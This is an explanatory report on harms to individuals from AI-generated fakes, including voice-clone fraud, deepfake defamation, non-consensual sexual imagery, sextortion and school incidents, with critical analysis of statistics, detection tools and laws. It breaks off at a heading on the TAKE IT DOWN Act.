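# Harms to individuals from AI-generated fake content: fraud, intimate images and child abuse imagery

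## The kinds of harm and how they are counted

Generative AI is software that produces text, sound, images and video on request, and it can imitate a real person's face, body and voice. People use it for parody and film-making, but also to defraud, blackmail and ruin reputations, and to make sexual images of adults and children who never posed for them. *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the best-known word for such imitations, deepfake, to the username of a Reddit user who in November 2017 opened a forum for putting the faces of female celebrities into pornographic videos. Reddit closed the forum three months later, but open-source developers took up the code and kept improving it.

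Some harms from AI-generated fakes happen only if someone believes the fake is real, but others happen even if nobody does. Proof of what is authentic can therefore stop a deception, but it does little about a sexual image that nobody mistakes for real. The remedies for those images are removal, legal liability and control of the tools used to make them.

The discussion uses nine terms of art.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
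|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | An image, video or recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to do or say something they did not | A video shows a well-known cardiologist recommending a cream he has never endorsed. |
| Voice clone | Synthetic speech that imitates a particular person, built from a recording of that person | A caller asks for help in a daughter's voice, copied from clips she posted online. |
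| Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) | Sexual or nude images of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent, whether real or AI-generated | A man posts private photographs of a former partner, or generates new ones. |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM) | Sexual imagery of children made or altered with AI, whether or not it depicts a real child | An offender uses AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a child into abuse imagery. |
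| Sextortion | Threatening to release sexual images of someone, real or fabricated, to obtain money, more images or compliance | A stranger sends a man a fake nude of himself and demands money not to forward it to his employer. |
| Nudify tool | An app, website or bot that turns an ordinary photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude | A user uploads a colleague's holiday picture and receives a fake nude of her. |
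| Open-weight model | An AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify outside its developer's control | A user installs an image generator on a home computer and deletes its filter against nudity. |
| Watermark | A machine-readable signal that a generator places in its output, so that software can recognise the content later | A generator adds a pattern to an image that the eye misses and a detector finds. |
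| Provenance metadata | A cryptographically signed record, attached to a file, of its making and editing | A camera signs each photograph with the time and the device. |

### The International AI Safety Report's category

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews research on the risks of AI. The governments that met at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, commissioned it as a recurring publication, and the second edition appeared in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the project, and more than 100 experts contributed. An advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback but had no control over the text. The report makes no policy recommendations.

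Section 2.1.1, "AI-generated content and criminal activity", lists four harms to individuals. Defamation means releasing fake content that shows someone in a compromising activity, such as sex or drug use, to damage their reputation or career or to drive them out of public life. Psychological abuse or bullying means making harmful representations of someone, often a child, mainly to traumatise them. The other two are fraud, such as using a voice clone to authorise a payment, and extortion, in which the perpetrator threatens to release fake content unless the victim pays. The section also discusses identity theft and, at length, sexual imagery of adults and children.

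Bengio and colleagues find that many of the tools for making fake content are free or cheap, need no technical skill and allow anonymous use. The targets of sexual fakes are overwhelmingly women and girls. Warning labels and detection software help only somewhat, and users of open-weight models can bypass developers' safeguards. They consider removing sexual content from training data to be among the more promising measures.

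Little of this was new. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had already warned of fraud in greater volume and of better quality, and of compromising content that violates a person's privacy, reputation or dignity. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had the same four headings as its successor, except that it called defamation "sabotage", with almost the same definition. The main change was in the evidence. The 2025 edition described most accounts of harm as anecdotal. A year later, Bengio and colleagues saw strong evidence that the harms occur, but still no good measure of how often. They also wrote that AI-generated content had become harder to tell from real content.

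### Whether anybody has to believe the fake

The report's headings sort harms by what the perpetrator does and wants. Another way is to sort them by how much harm would remain if everyone who saw or heard the file immediately knew it was fake.

A cloned voice can be used to trick someone into sending money. In March 2019 the chief executive of a British energy firm wired $243,000 to a supplier in Hungary after a call from someone who sounded like the head of the German parent company. Ajder and colleagues got this account from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes. If the chief executive had recognised the voice as fake, the call would have been only a nuisance. The whole loss depended on one person believing the voice during the call, so calling back on a known number would have prevented it.

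A nude openly labelled as fake violates the subject's consent even if it deceives nobody. DeepNude, a nudify tool released in June 2019, put a large visible mark over pictures from its free version. The $50 paid version left a small mark designating the image as "fake". Viewers who saw the mark had no grounds to think the picture real, but it still showed them a sexual image of a real woman without her consent. The label prevents the false belief that she posed only until somebody crops it out. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Ajder and colleagues that sexual deepfakes tell people "that their bodies are not their own" and can make it hard to stay online, keep a job or feel safe.

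Sextortion with fake images is harder to classify. The target knows the image is fake, so the threat works without deceiving anyone. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a case in which someone used apparently AI-generated nudes to extort a man in Wichita, Kansas. Such a threat depends on how the target expects other people to react. If he fears that his employer will think the picture is real, a convincing way to prove it fake would weaken the threat. If he fears that colleagues will laugh at it whatever they believe, proof would not help. In both cases the fear, and perhaps the payment, come before any third party has seen the image. The harm therefore depends partly on what the target expects others to believe.

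The report's other headings can also be divided by whether the harm depends on people believing the content. An athlete shown taking drugs in a fabricated picture loses contracts because sponsors believe it, which puts most defamation alongside fraud. The match is imperfect because, as the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* points out, people often keep their first emotional response after they learn that the content is false. Bullying does not depend on belief, because pupils who share a fake nude of a classmate may know which app produced it. Bengio and colleagues conclude that child sexual abuse material does harm even when viewers correctly identify it as AI-generated, so detection alone cannot deal with it. A single sexual image can do both kinds of harm, damaging a woman's reputation among those it fools and her privacy among everyone else.

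### What each source of evidence measures

Bengio and colleagues conclude that systematic data on the prevalence and severity of these harms remain limited, mainly because embarrassment or fear of further harm keeps individuals and institutions from reporting them. They add that most of the evidence comes from collections of incidents rather than studies of whole populations. They find little expert consensus about the prevalence of child sexual abuse material in schools, extortion with AI, or sabotage.

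Incident databases are collections of news stories. The largest in this field belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial service scans more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (actual harm), hazards (possible harm) and unrelated matter, and merge duplicates. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be counted as a separate event. The method changed in November 2024, and the OECD has been re-annotating older entries since. The OECD's figures for the number of incidents and hazards found are inconsistent, at about 10 a day in one place and about 30 in another.

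Bengio and colleagues include a chart from this monitor in which monthly events involving AI-generated content climb steeply after 2021. News reports of such events did increase, but harm may not have risen at the same rate. Journalists also wrote far more about AI in those years, and the OECD observes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

The AI Incident Database, a separate archive that takes public submissions, also depends on press coverage and on where its editors look. Time magazine reported that the database's incidents rose 50% year on year from 2022 to 2024, and attributed part of the rise to media coverage. Of the 109 records added between February and April 2026, Atherton classes 22 as scams with synthetic media and 11 as synthetic sexual abuse. At least nine of the 22 scams come from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and several date from 2023 or 2024. Atherton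 had been searching Balkan news sources for missed cases. The number of records also can't be read as a count of victims, because a single entry can cover one man's loss or an app with thousands of users.

Complaints to authorities, such as those the FBI collects on internet crime, reflect victims' experience more directly and often record the sum involved. They leave out victims who never reported the fraud or never noticed it. They are also weak evidence of AI's role, because someone who hears a convincing voice on the phone can seldom tell a clone from a good mimic. In the British energy firm's case, for example, the insurer called the voice synthetic, but nobody released a recording, and Ajder and colleagues noted that no concrete evidence supported the claim.

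Hotlines take reports of suspected child sexual abuse imagery from the public and internet companies, and analysts assess them. Hotline totals include only material that someone found and reported, so they miss images that an offender generates and never shares. A rise from one year to the next may come from more offending or from better searching.

Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone, but they rely on memory and on the respondent's ability to recognise a fake. In *Behind the Deepfake*, Sippy, Enock and colleagues (2024) asked 1,403 UK adults in early summer 2024 which kinds of deepfake they had encountered. Of these, 18.8% reported pornographic deepfakes, 9% reported fraudulent fakes impersonating someone they knew, and 15.8% reported other potentially harmful ones, such as health misinformation. Bengio and colleagues mistakenly cite the survey as showing that 15% of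 UK adults have seen deepfake pornography, when 15% is the average of the three categories.

Sippy and colleagues also checked the reliability of respondents' recall by mixing descriptions of political deepfakes that had circulated with invented ones. On average 9.1% recalled the real ones and 3.5% recalled the invented ones, so more than a third of the apparent recall may have been false memory. They did not run this check on the pornographic figure. Undercounting is just as likely, because people fooled by a deepfake cannot report having seen one, and two thirds of the sample were unsure whether they could spot one. Seeing a fake is also different from being its subject, and surveys that ask about victimisation produce much lower numbers.

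### Where the 96% comes from

The most quoted statistic in the field is that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic. Bengio and colleagues repeat it in the present tense and without a date. Their source is *The State of Deepfakes*, published in September 2019 by Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed detection software. The 2025 edition of their report did give the year, calling it "a 2019 study".

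Ajder and colleagues found 14,678 deepfake videos in data they collected in June and July 2019. Of these, 13,254 were on websites devoted to pornographic deepfakes (nine sites, according to Tech Times, 2019) and 802 were on mainstream pornography sites, for a total of 14,056, or 96%. The remaining 622 or so came from YouTube and three smaller video platforms. IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* reports that a count by the same company in December 2018 found about half as many videos and the same 96% share.

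The result depended a good deal on the search method. To find dedicated sites, Ajder and colleagues typed phrases such as "deepfake porn website" into Google and followed links from deepfake forums. On mainstream pornography sites, they searched for "deepfake" and recorded the number of results. The same search on YouTube returned too many videos about deepfakes, so they limited it to channels that exclusively or largely published deepfakes. These methods find fakes whose makers advertise them as fakes. They would miss a fraudster's video of a banker, which carries no such label, and any clip sent by private message. The count also excluded voice clones and still images, and all its sources were from the English-speaking internet.

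The finding that 99% of the people in the pornographic videos worked in entertainment also needs care, because the method would have left out most private individuals. The researchers took names from video titles and looked up gender, nationality and profession in Wikidata, a public database that mostly covers well-known people.

The 96% figure is seven years old and cannot describe 2026, because the total it was based on has changed greatly. Sippy and colleagues cite an industry count of 95,820 deepfake videos by 2023. In their own survey, 49.3% of respondents had come across deepfakes made for entertainment or education, and 18.8% had come across pornographic ones. These percentages count viewers rather than videos, so they cannot be used to update the 96%. A lower share would not necessarily mean less abuse, because the number of sexual deepfakes can grow while other kinds grow faster.

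The 2019 count is better evidence on a narrower point. Fortune (2019), covering the study, called the vast majority of deepfakes "obvious fakes", and visitors to the dedicated sites went there for fakes. Videos on four of those sites had drawn more than 134 million views, and the researchers found no pornographic deepfakes of men.

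## Fraud, impersonation and false claims about real people

Deepfake fraud only has to fool the victim until the money is gone. Voice clones suit this well because they are cheap to make and a person on the telephone has little else to judge by.

### Cloning a voice from a short recording

A voice-cloning system first learns how human speech sounds in general from recordings of many speakers, so it needs very little audio of the person it imitates. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes the two networks involved. An encoder reduces the sample to numbers that capture the voice's characteristics. A decoder applies these to typed text, which it reads aloud, or to another recording, changing the voice but keeping the words. If the software runs fast enough, a caller can hold a live conversation in someone else's voice. Commercial tools need only a few seconds of audio, about the length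 of a voicemail greeting.

The usual evidence that voice clones fool people is a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues. According to *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026), listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites the 80% as the share of cases in which people mistook the clone for the real speaker. This slightly overstates the result, because a listener can recognise whose voice it is and still suspect that it is AI-generated.

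### Four frauds

In a family emergency scam, a caller makes it seem that a relative is in trouble and needs money at once. Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in June 2023 that she had answered a call from an unknown number and heard her 15-year-old daughter sobbing. A man demanded $1 million for the girl's release, then $50,000. While DeStefano kept him talking, other parents nearby called the police and her husband, who found the daughter safe. The use of a voice clone is an inference from DeStefano's certainty about what she heard. *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) reports a similar call and a marketing professor's advice that families agree on a safe word, which a scammer with a cloned voice would not know.

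Some fraudsters impersonate executives to steal a company's money. In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a confidential transaction, apparently from the chief financial officer. The employee suspected phishing, but a video conference in which the officer and several colleagues looked and sounded right ended those doubts. Hong Kong police said that all the others on the call were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers worth HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that fakes combining video, audio and text seem easier to detect than audio or text alone, but people in the experiments behind this finding are looking for fakes.

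Romance and investment schemes often overlap and take weeks or months. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people suspected of taking about US$46 million from men across Asia. The suspects allegedly posed as attractive women, used face-swapping software when a target asked for a video call, and directed the men to a fake cryptocurrency platform. The FBI Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes other schemes, in which "investment clubs" recruit victims with AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives.

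People still do most of the work in these schemes. *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026), a SmarterArticles blog post that retells trade-press reports, describes Editone, a tool that Eric Huber of TD Bank demonstrated at a security conference in August 2026. An operator loads a victim's profile and an invented persona, and the software drafts the replies. It can also clone voices. Huber stressed that such tools make workers more effective but do not automate the scam. Many of the operators are trafficked people in scam compounds in Cambodia and Myanmar.

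The fourth type of fraud uses fakes to pass remote identity checks, in which a bank's software compares a customer's selfie or short video with an identity document. Hong Kong police described a 2023 case in which fraudsters used eight lost identity cards to make 90 loan applications and 54 bank account registrations. They used deepfakes of the cardholders to get past facial recognition at least 20 times. The person impersonated may never see the fake, and may first hear of it from a lender. SmarterArticles also mentions ProKYC, a kit that forges selfies with identity cards and adds false location data.

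### Counting the losses

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its 2025 figures. It labelled 2.2% of complaints (22,364 of 1,008,597) "AI related". Reported losses in those complaints came to $893 million, or 4.3% of the $20.9 billion total.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all AI-related losses | AI share of all losses in this crime type |
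|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 71% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise (including fake executives) | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | 1.0% |
| Technical or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| All AI-related complaints | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 100% | 4.3% |

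Family distress calls, which the FBI files under confidence fraud, cost just over $5 million. That is about 0.6% of the AI-related total, even if every call used a cloned voice, which the FBI does not state. The breakdown is also incomplete, because the FBI assigns each complaint one crime type, but its AI rows add up to only 13,496 complaints and about $799 million.

The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The count therefore leaves out victims who never suspected a clone, and it can include people who lost money to a firm that advertised "AI trading" but used no AI. The FBI does not say how many of the investment complaints are of this second kind.

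Such pitches can bring in very large sums. The CFTC, the US regulator of futures markets, says the head of Mirror Trading International took more than $1.7 billion in bitcoin from at least 23,000 people by making promises about a trading bot. Corso (2026) reports in *SEC Says AI Crypto Trading Bot Was $12M Ponzi Scheme* that in May 2026 the US securities regulator accused a Texas man of falsely promising investors an AI-operated cryptocurrency bot.

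SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", and PPC Land considers an undercount almost certain. Both overlook the advertising problem, which inflates the figure. The FBI argues that AI's small share of investment losses shows that many victims do not realise AI was involved, but the share would be just as small if most of those frauds used no AI.

Gallup surveyed 5,173 US adults in January and February 2026 for *United States of Scams* (2026). About 6% said they had lost money to a scam in 2025. Multiplying that share by the adult population and the average loss of $4,371 gives about $68 billion in losses to scams of every kind. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, because the average depends heavily on a few large losses. Malek Ash (2026) reports in *Scam Victims Report Billions Lost and Harm to Mental Health* that 56% of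 the scams involved losses of $500 or less.

Respondents said AI or a deepfake was involved in 12% of the scams. This figure comes from 472 people who described scams against themselves or someone in their household, and its margin of error is about five percentage points. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. The figure is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but Gallup asked about AI directly, while the FBI's label depends on what people mention in their complaints. Scams involving AI may cost more or less than average, so they do not necessarily account for 12% of the $68 billion.

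The survey's funders have a stake in the subject. They include the bank JPMorganChase, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Meta, the dating company Match Group, and two companies that sell protection against fraud, Feedzai and Netcraft. The other funders are the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, Checkr.org, Navy Federal Credit Union, Somos and an industry group against messaging abuse. Gallup says the findings do not necessarily represent the funders' views.

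Only 13% of the scams in the survey reached the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, or federal law enforcement, so official totals greatly undercount scams in general. The FTC (2026) recorded $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025, nearly three times the 2020 level, but that figure covers impersonation by any means, with or without AI.

The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, estimates AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). This figure and the group's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's equivalent. The $6.3 billion therefore looks like the FBI's AI figure scaled up for under-reporting, with the same doubts about what counts as AI.

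### Fabricated recordings and invented accusations

Defamation also works only if people believe the fake, but those deceived may be a whole town. In January 2024 a recording spread online in which Eric Eiswert, principal of Pikesville High School in Maryland, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. He received threats, the school system removed him from the building while it investigated, and police guarded his home. Forensic experts found signs of AI generation and editing in the recording, and in April police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, whom Eiswert had been investigating over school money. A year later Darien accepted a conviction for disrupting school operations, without admitting guilt, and received four months in jail.

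A claimant in a US defamation suit must generally prove that the defendant made a false statement of fact about them to at least one other person, was at fault, and caused harm. A private person usually has to show only negligence, while a public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. These rules apply easily to a fake recording, because it presents someone as saying words they never said, and whoever fabricated it knew that.

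A chatbot's mistake is harder to fit into the scheme. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it invented an accusation that Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. The journalist soon established that this was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia trial court ruled for the company. The court held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors and what this journalist knew. It also found no proof of negligence, of the higher level of fault that a public figure must show, or of damage.

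A disclaimer therefore changes how a reasonable reader understands a false statement. Walters also had an unusually weak case on harm, because the only known reader did not believe the claim. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company that sued Google in 2025, alleged that customers had cancelled contracts after reading a false AI-generated search summary about it. A general warning may be a weaker defence when customers have acted on the error.

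The Georgia ruling does not bind courts elsewhere. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an interim injunction against xAI over a false claim by its chatbot Grok about the funding of Campact, a German campaign group. Under German law a claimant can get an order to stop a false statement without proving fault or financial loss, so the grounds on which Walters lost matter much less there. In August 2025 Meta settled a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over its chatbot's false statements, which left the legal question undecided.

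### Detectors, watermarks and signed records

People often fail to recognise fake speech, and they have become more likely to mistake genuine speech for fake. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026) collected 35,532 judgements from 1,768 listeners and compared them with a smaller test from 2021. Listeners identified 71.2% of fake clips, almost the same as before, but their accuracy on genuine clips fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to detect, and listeners identified only 61.3% of them.

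Video gives people more cues for detecting fakes, but not everyone benefits equally. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), hearing participants classified 88.0% of audiovisual clips correctly, compared with 76.4% for deaf and hard-of-hearing participants, mainly because deaf and hard-of-hearing participants more often mistook authentic clips for fakes.

Detection software looks for statistical traces that generators leave behind. The detector in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* was right 94.5% of the time, but only 83.7% of the time on speech from systems that build it piece by piece, as a language model builds text. A detector's result is a probability and can be wrong when the speech comes from a new generator or over a noisy phone line, so finding no sign of a fake does not prove that a voice is genuine.

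Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 1 call in 1,000 is cloned and that a detector is right 95% of the time on both cloned and genuine calls. Out of 100,000 calls, it would flag 95 of the 100 cloned ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 genuine ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or about 2%, would be correct. The detector could still help a bank choose which calls to check again, but if the bank blocked every flagged call, most of the callers it blocked would be genuine customers.

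SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, marks images, audio, video and text from Google's models and from partners that adopt it. Finding the mark is strong evidence that a participating tool made or altered at least part of the file. Its absence proves very little, because the file may come from a generator that doesn't add it, or heavy editing may have weakened it. A forger may also try to add the watermark to a genuine picture to discredit the picture.

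The main standard for provenance metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body. A valid signature shows which key signed the record and that the signed content has not changed since. It does not show that the image depicts a real scene, since a camera can sign a photograph of a screen. A missing record proves nothing, because most genuine files never had one and a screenshot or upload can strip it. Signing devices can also fail. In 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image that should not have qualified.

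These tools would have helped Eiswert only a little. He had no original to produce, because he had never made the remarks, and the person who faked them had no reason to mark the fake. Signed records are more useful to a bank, broadcaster or other regular publisher of genuine material, whose audience can learn to expect the signature.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide generators to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. For generators already on the market by then, a deal that EU negotiators reached in May 2026 delayed this duty until 2 December 2026. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, though the requirements are lighter for evidently artistic or satirical work. Purely personal use is exempt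 from the disclosure duty. Fraudsters will not label their fakes voluntarily, so the law can help against fraud mainly through marks that the provider's software adds automatically.

### Robocalls, impersonation and checks that need no detection

In February 2024, weeks after a cloned voice of President Biden told New Hampshire voters to stay at home, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. Robocalls that use such voices therefore generally need the recipient's prior consent, whether or not the recipient notices that the voice is fake, and recipients can sue for $500 or more per call. The ruling now carries less weight in private suits, because the Supreme Court held in June 2025 that trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the law.

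The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a government body or a business and lets the agency seek refunds and civil penalties in federal court. The agency proposed extending the rule to the impersonation of individuals and to companies that knowingly supply the means of impersonation, but the rule in force includes neither extension. It therefore does not cover a caller who poses only as somebody's grandson, although ordinary fraud law does. Both agencies also have to find the caller, who may be abroad.

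Calling the supposed caller back on a known number avoids that problem. *AI is making financial scams harder to spot* (Huffman, 2026) also recommends relying on a call you place yourself. This works even against a perfect clone because it checks the phone line rather than the voice. SecureWorld argues that voice cloning has made even a call to a "known" number unreliable. That is true if the number came from the suspicious message, or if the fraudster has taken over the real person's line. The FBI received 971 complaints in 2025 about SIM swaps, a common way of taking over a line, so the danger is real but looks small compared with the number of people who never call back.

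Payment delays give the victim time to check the request and the bank time to stop the money. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold a suspicious payment for up to an extra 72 hours. Speed also matters after the transfer. PPC Land reports that in 2025 the FBI's recovery team froze $679 million (58%) of the $1.16 billion in attempted thefts it pursued with banks.

Waiting a day protects people much better against a fake kidnapping than against a romance scam that has lasted months. When FBI agents contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% did not yet know they were being scammed. These victims need someone outside the relationship, such as a bank employee or a relative, to ask where the money is going.

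## Sexual images of real people made without consent

A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her has lost control over who sees her sexually, whether or not they believe it is real. The US Senate took this view in January 2026 when it passed the *DEFIANCE Act of 2025*, which would let victims sue. According to the bill's findings, labelling an image as fake does not mitigate the harm. Victims may fear going out in case the people they meet have seen the images, and some withdraw from online spaces and public debate.

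### Harm without deception

Those findings are legislators' judgements. Research on victims mostly covers intimate images in general, including real ones. For *Prevalence and Impacts of Image-Based Sexual Abuse Victimization*, Umbach, Henry and Beard (2025) surveyed 16,693 adults in ten countries in mid-2023. Of those who had experienced any such abuse, 61.4% reported at least one harm and 33.4% reported damage to their mental health. Women reported mental health damage 1.69 times as often as men. People who described other harms in their own words most often mentioned mistrust, followed by fear (including fear that others would find out) and then shame. Many of these people were describing real photographs, so the survey cannot show how much harm a fake does by itself.

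Some respondents reported no harm. One Dutch woman did not mind that a man still had footage of her, because he had kept it to himself. The philosopher Carl Öhman raised a related question in 2020. He asked why people should condemn a fake that its maker never shows to anyone, when few would condemn a private sexual fantasy about an acquaintance. Öhman argued that the wrong lies in the wider practice, which degrades women as a group, rather than in the single private act. Another reason to condemn the fake is that, unlike a fantasy, it can leak, or its subject can come across it on somebody's phone.

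The public mostly sides with the victims. In all ten countries surveyed, the typical respondent strongly rejected the statement that people shouldn't get upset if someone makes a fake sexual video of them. Respondents thought sharing real images deserved criminal punishment slightly more than sharing fakes of ordinary people, by 0.27 points on a scale from −2 to 2.

Fear of sexual deepfakes can lead people to withdraw from social media before they become victims. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026), a survey of 1,314 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, found that 67% were at least somewhat worried about appearing in one. Of those, 23% said the worry had led them to post pictures of themselves less often, and 9% said it had led them to delete social media accounts. If they described their motives accurately, that is about 15% and 6% of all teenagers surveyed.

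### How many people, and who

The claim that 2.2% of adults have been victims of deepfake pornography usually comes from the ten-country survey. The figure combines people who said that someone had made such content of them (1.2%), shared it (1.3%) or threatened to share it (1.2%). It leaves out the still pictures that nudify tools produce, because respondents who reported a digitally altered sexual image were asked whether it was a deepfake only if they said it was a video.

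Umbach and colleagues got a much higher figure from a broader question in the same survey, with 8.0% of adults saying someone had digitally altered their face or body, without permission, to show them nude or in a sexual way. That question covered ordinary photo editing as well as AI. The share of adults shown in AI-made sexual fakes of any kind was probably between the two figures in 2023, and it may have grown in the three years since.

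Results from three surveys of American teenagers differ far more. One is *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) by Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology against child sexual abuse. The others are the Common Sense Media survey and an academic study by Steel (2026), *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*.

| Survey | Teenagers aged 13–17 | What they reported | Share |
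|---|---|---|---|
| Thorn | Part of a wider sample of young people | Being a direct victim of deepfake nudes | 6% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314, autumn 2025 | Having seen AI-generated sexual content of themselves | about 5% |
| Common Sense Media | 1,314, autumn 2025 | Having made AI-generated sexual content of any kind | 8% |
| Steel | 557 | Someone making a sexualised AI image of them without consent | 36.3% |
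| Steel | 557 | Having made at least one image with a nudify tool | 55.3% |

The margin of error on Steel's 36.3% is only about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Both Steel and Common Sense Media call their samples nationally representative, so the difference must come from the wording, the recruitment or the honesty of the answers. "Sexualised" may have covered much milder pictures than nudes. Two surveys with different questions give figures near 5%, which is the safer estimate until someone reproduces Steel's result. The 5% is calculated from the 44% of teenagers who had seen AI-generated sexual content and the roughly one in nine of that group who had seen themselves in it. It leaves out victims who never saw the image and includes any teenagers who made the image themselves.

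Almost everyone counted in published deepfake pornography is a woman, yet in the ten-country survey more men (9.4%) than women (6.6%) reported an altered sexual image. Both findings can be true because surveys also capture jokes between friends that never reach a website. Men were more likely to call the experience funny or flattering, while women were more likely to report humiliation, fear and depression. A few careless answers can also distort a figure as small as 1.2%. The survey is therefore weak evidence that men are the main targets, though it is better evidence that similar acts hurt women more.

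Perpetrators are mostly men and usually know the victim. Among victims of image abuse of all kinds, 56.6% said the perpetrator was a man and 30.5% said it was a woman. Almost half said it was a current or former partner. In responses to Common Sense Media, 11% of teenage boys and 4% of teenage girls said they had made AI-generated sexual content.

### In schools

In October 2023, boys at Westfield High School in New Jersey used a nudify tool to make fake nude images of more than 30 female classmates from photographs on social media. The school temporarily suspended one boy, and the girls kept attending classes with the boys who had made the images.

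Schools have responded very differently. A middle school in Beverly Hills, California, expelled five pupils in March 2024 over fake nudes of 16 classmates. Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania received a tip in late 2023 but did not alert the police, and the number of girls affected grew to about 60. Its head left after parents and pupils protested, and prosecutors charged two boys. Common Sense Media recounts that a Louisiana middle school expelled one of the victims for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images.

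The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, found that 12% of high school students had heard of such images of someone connected with their school. That figure measures awareness rather than the number of images, since a whole year group can hear of one picture. Only 13% of teenagers in the Common Sense Media survey would feel comfortable talking to a teacher or counsellor about disturbing AI-generated content, while 42% would feel comfortable talking to a parent. A school that waits for victims to come forward will therefore miss most cases.

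### Threats with fabricated images

Sextortion used to require a real nude, which the offender had to coax out of the victim or steal. Offenders can now make a fake one from an ordinary profile picture, so people who have never sent anyone an intimate picture are also at risk. The offender often attaches a list of the victim's relatives or followers and demands money within hours. Elijah Heacock, a 16-year-old in Kentucky, died by suicide in February 2025 after someone demanded $3,000 over what his parents said was an AI-generated nude of him.

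Nobody knows how much sextortion involves fakes. The FBI received more than 75,000 sextortion complaints in 2025, but that total includes both real and fabricated images. In the ten-country survey, 14.5% of adults had faced a threat to release intimate images, but only 1.2% had faced one involving a deepfake video (Henry, 2024, *Sextortion*). Most threats in 2023 therefore seem to have involved something other than deepfake video. Authorities now treat fabrication as a routine method. In November 2026, Wisconsin's consumer protection agency warned of scammers who exploit people with realistic altered images (Kiser, 2026, *Rising A.I. Scams*).

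Other fraudsters also target frightened victims. In October 2026, a federal court temporarily halted the business of Digital Forensics at the FTC's request. The FTC accuses the company of misleading customers into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks.

### Two scandals that moved legislators

In January 2024, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X. One post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before X removed it. X then blocked searches for her name. Within days, senators from both parties introduced the first version of the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate passed it that July, but the House of Representatives never voted on it.

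The victims in South Korea's crisis were mostly private citizens. In August 2024 journalists exposed chat rooms on the messaging service Telegram where members submitted photographs of classmates, teachers and relatives and received fake nudes of them. Many of the rooms were devoted to a particular school or university. One room had about 220,000 members. Police arrested 682 suspects over sexual deepfakes in 2024, about 80% of them teenagers.

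Within weeks, the National Assembly raised the maximum sentence for making or distributing sexual deepfakes from five years to seven. Prosecutors no longer have to prove that the maker intended to distribute them. The Assembly also made possessing, buying or watching them a crime punishable by up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly US$22,000). Few other countries punish people for viewing sexual deepfakes of adults.

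### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

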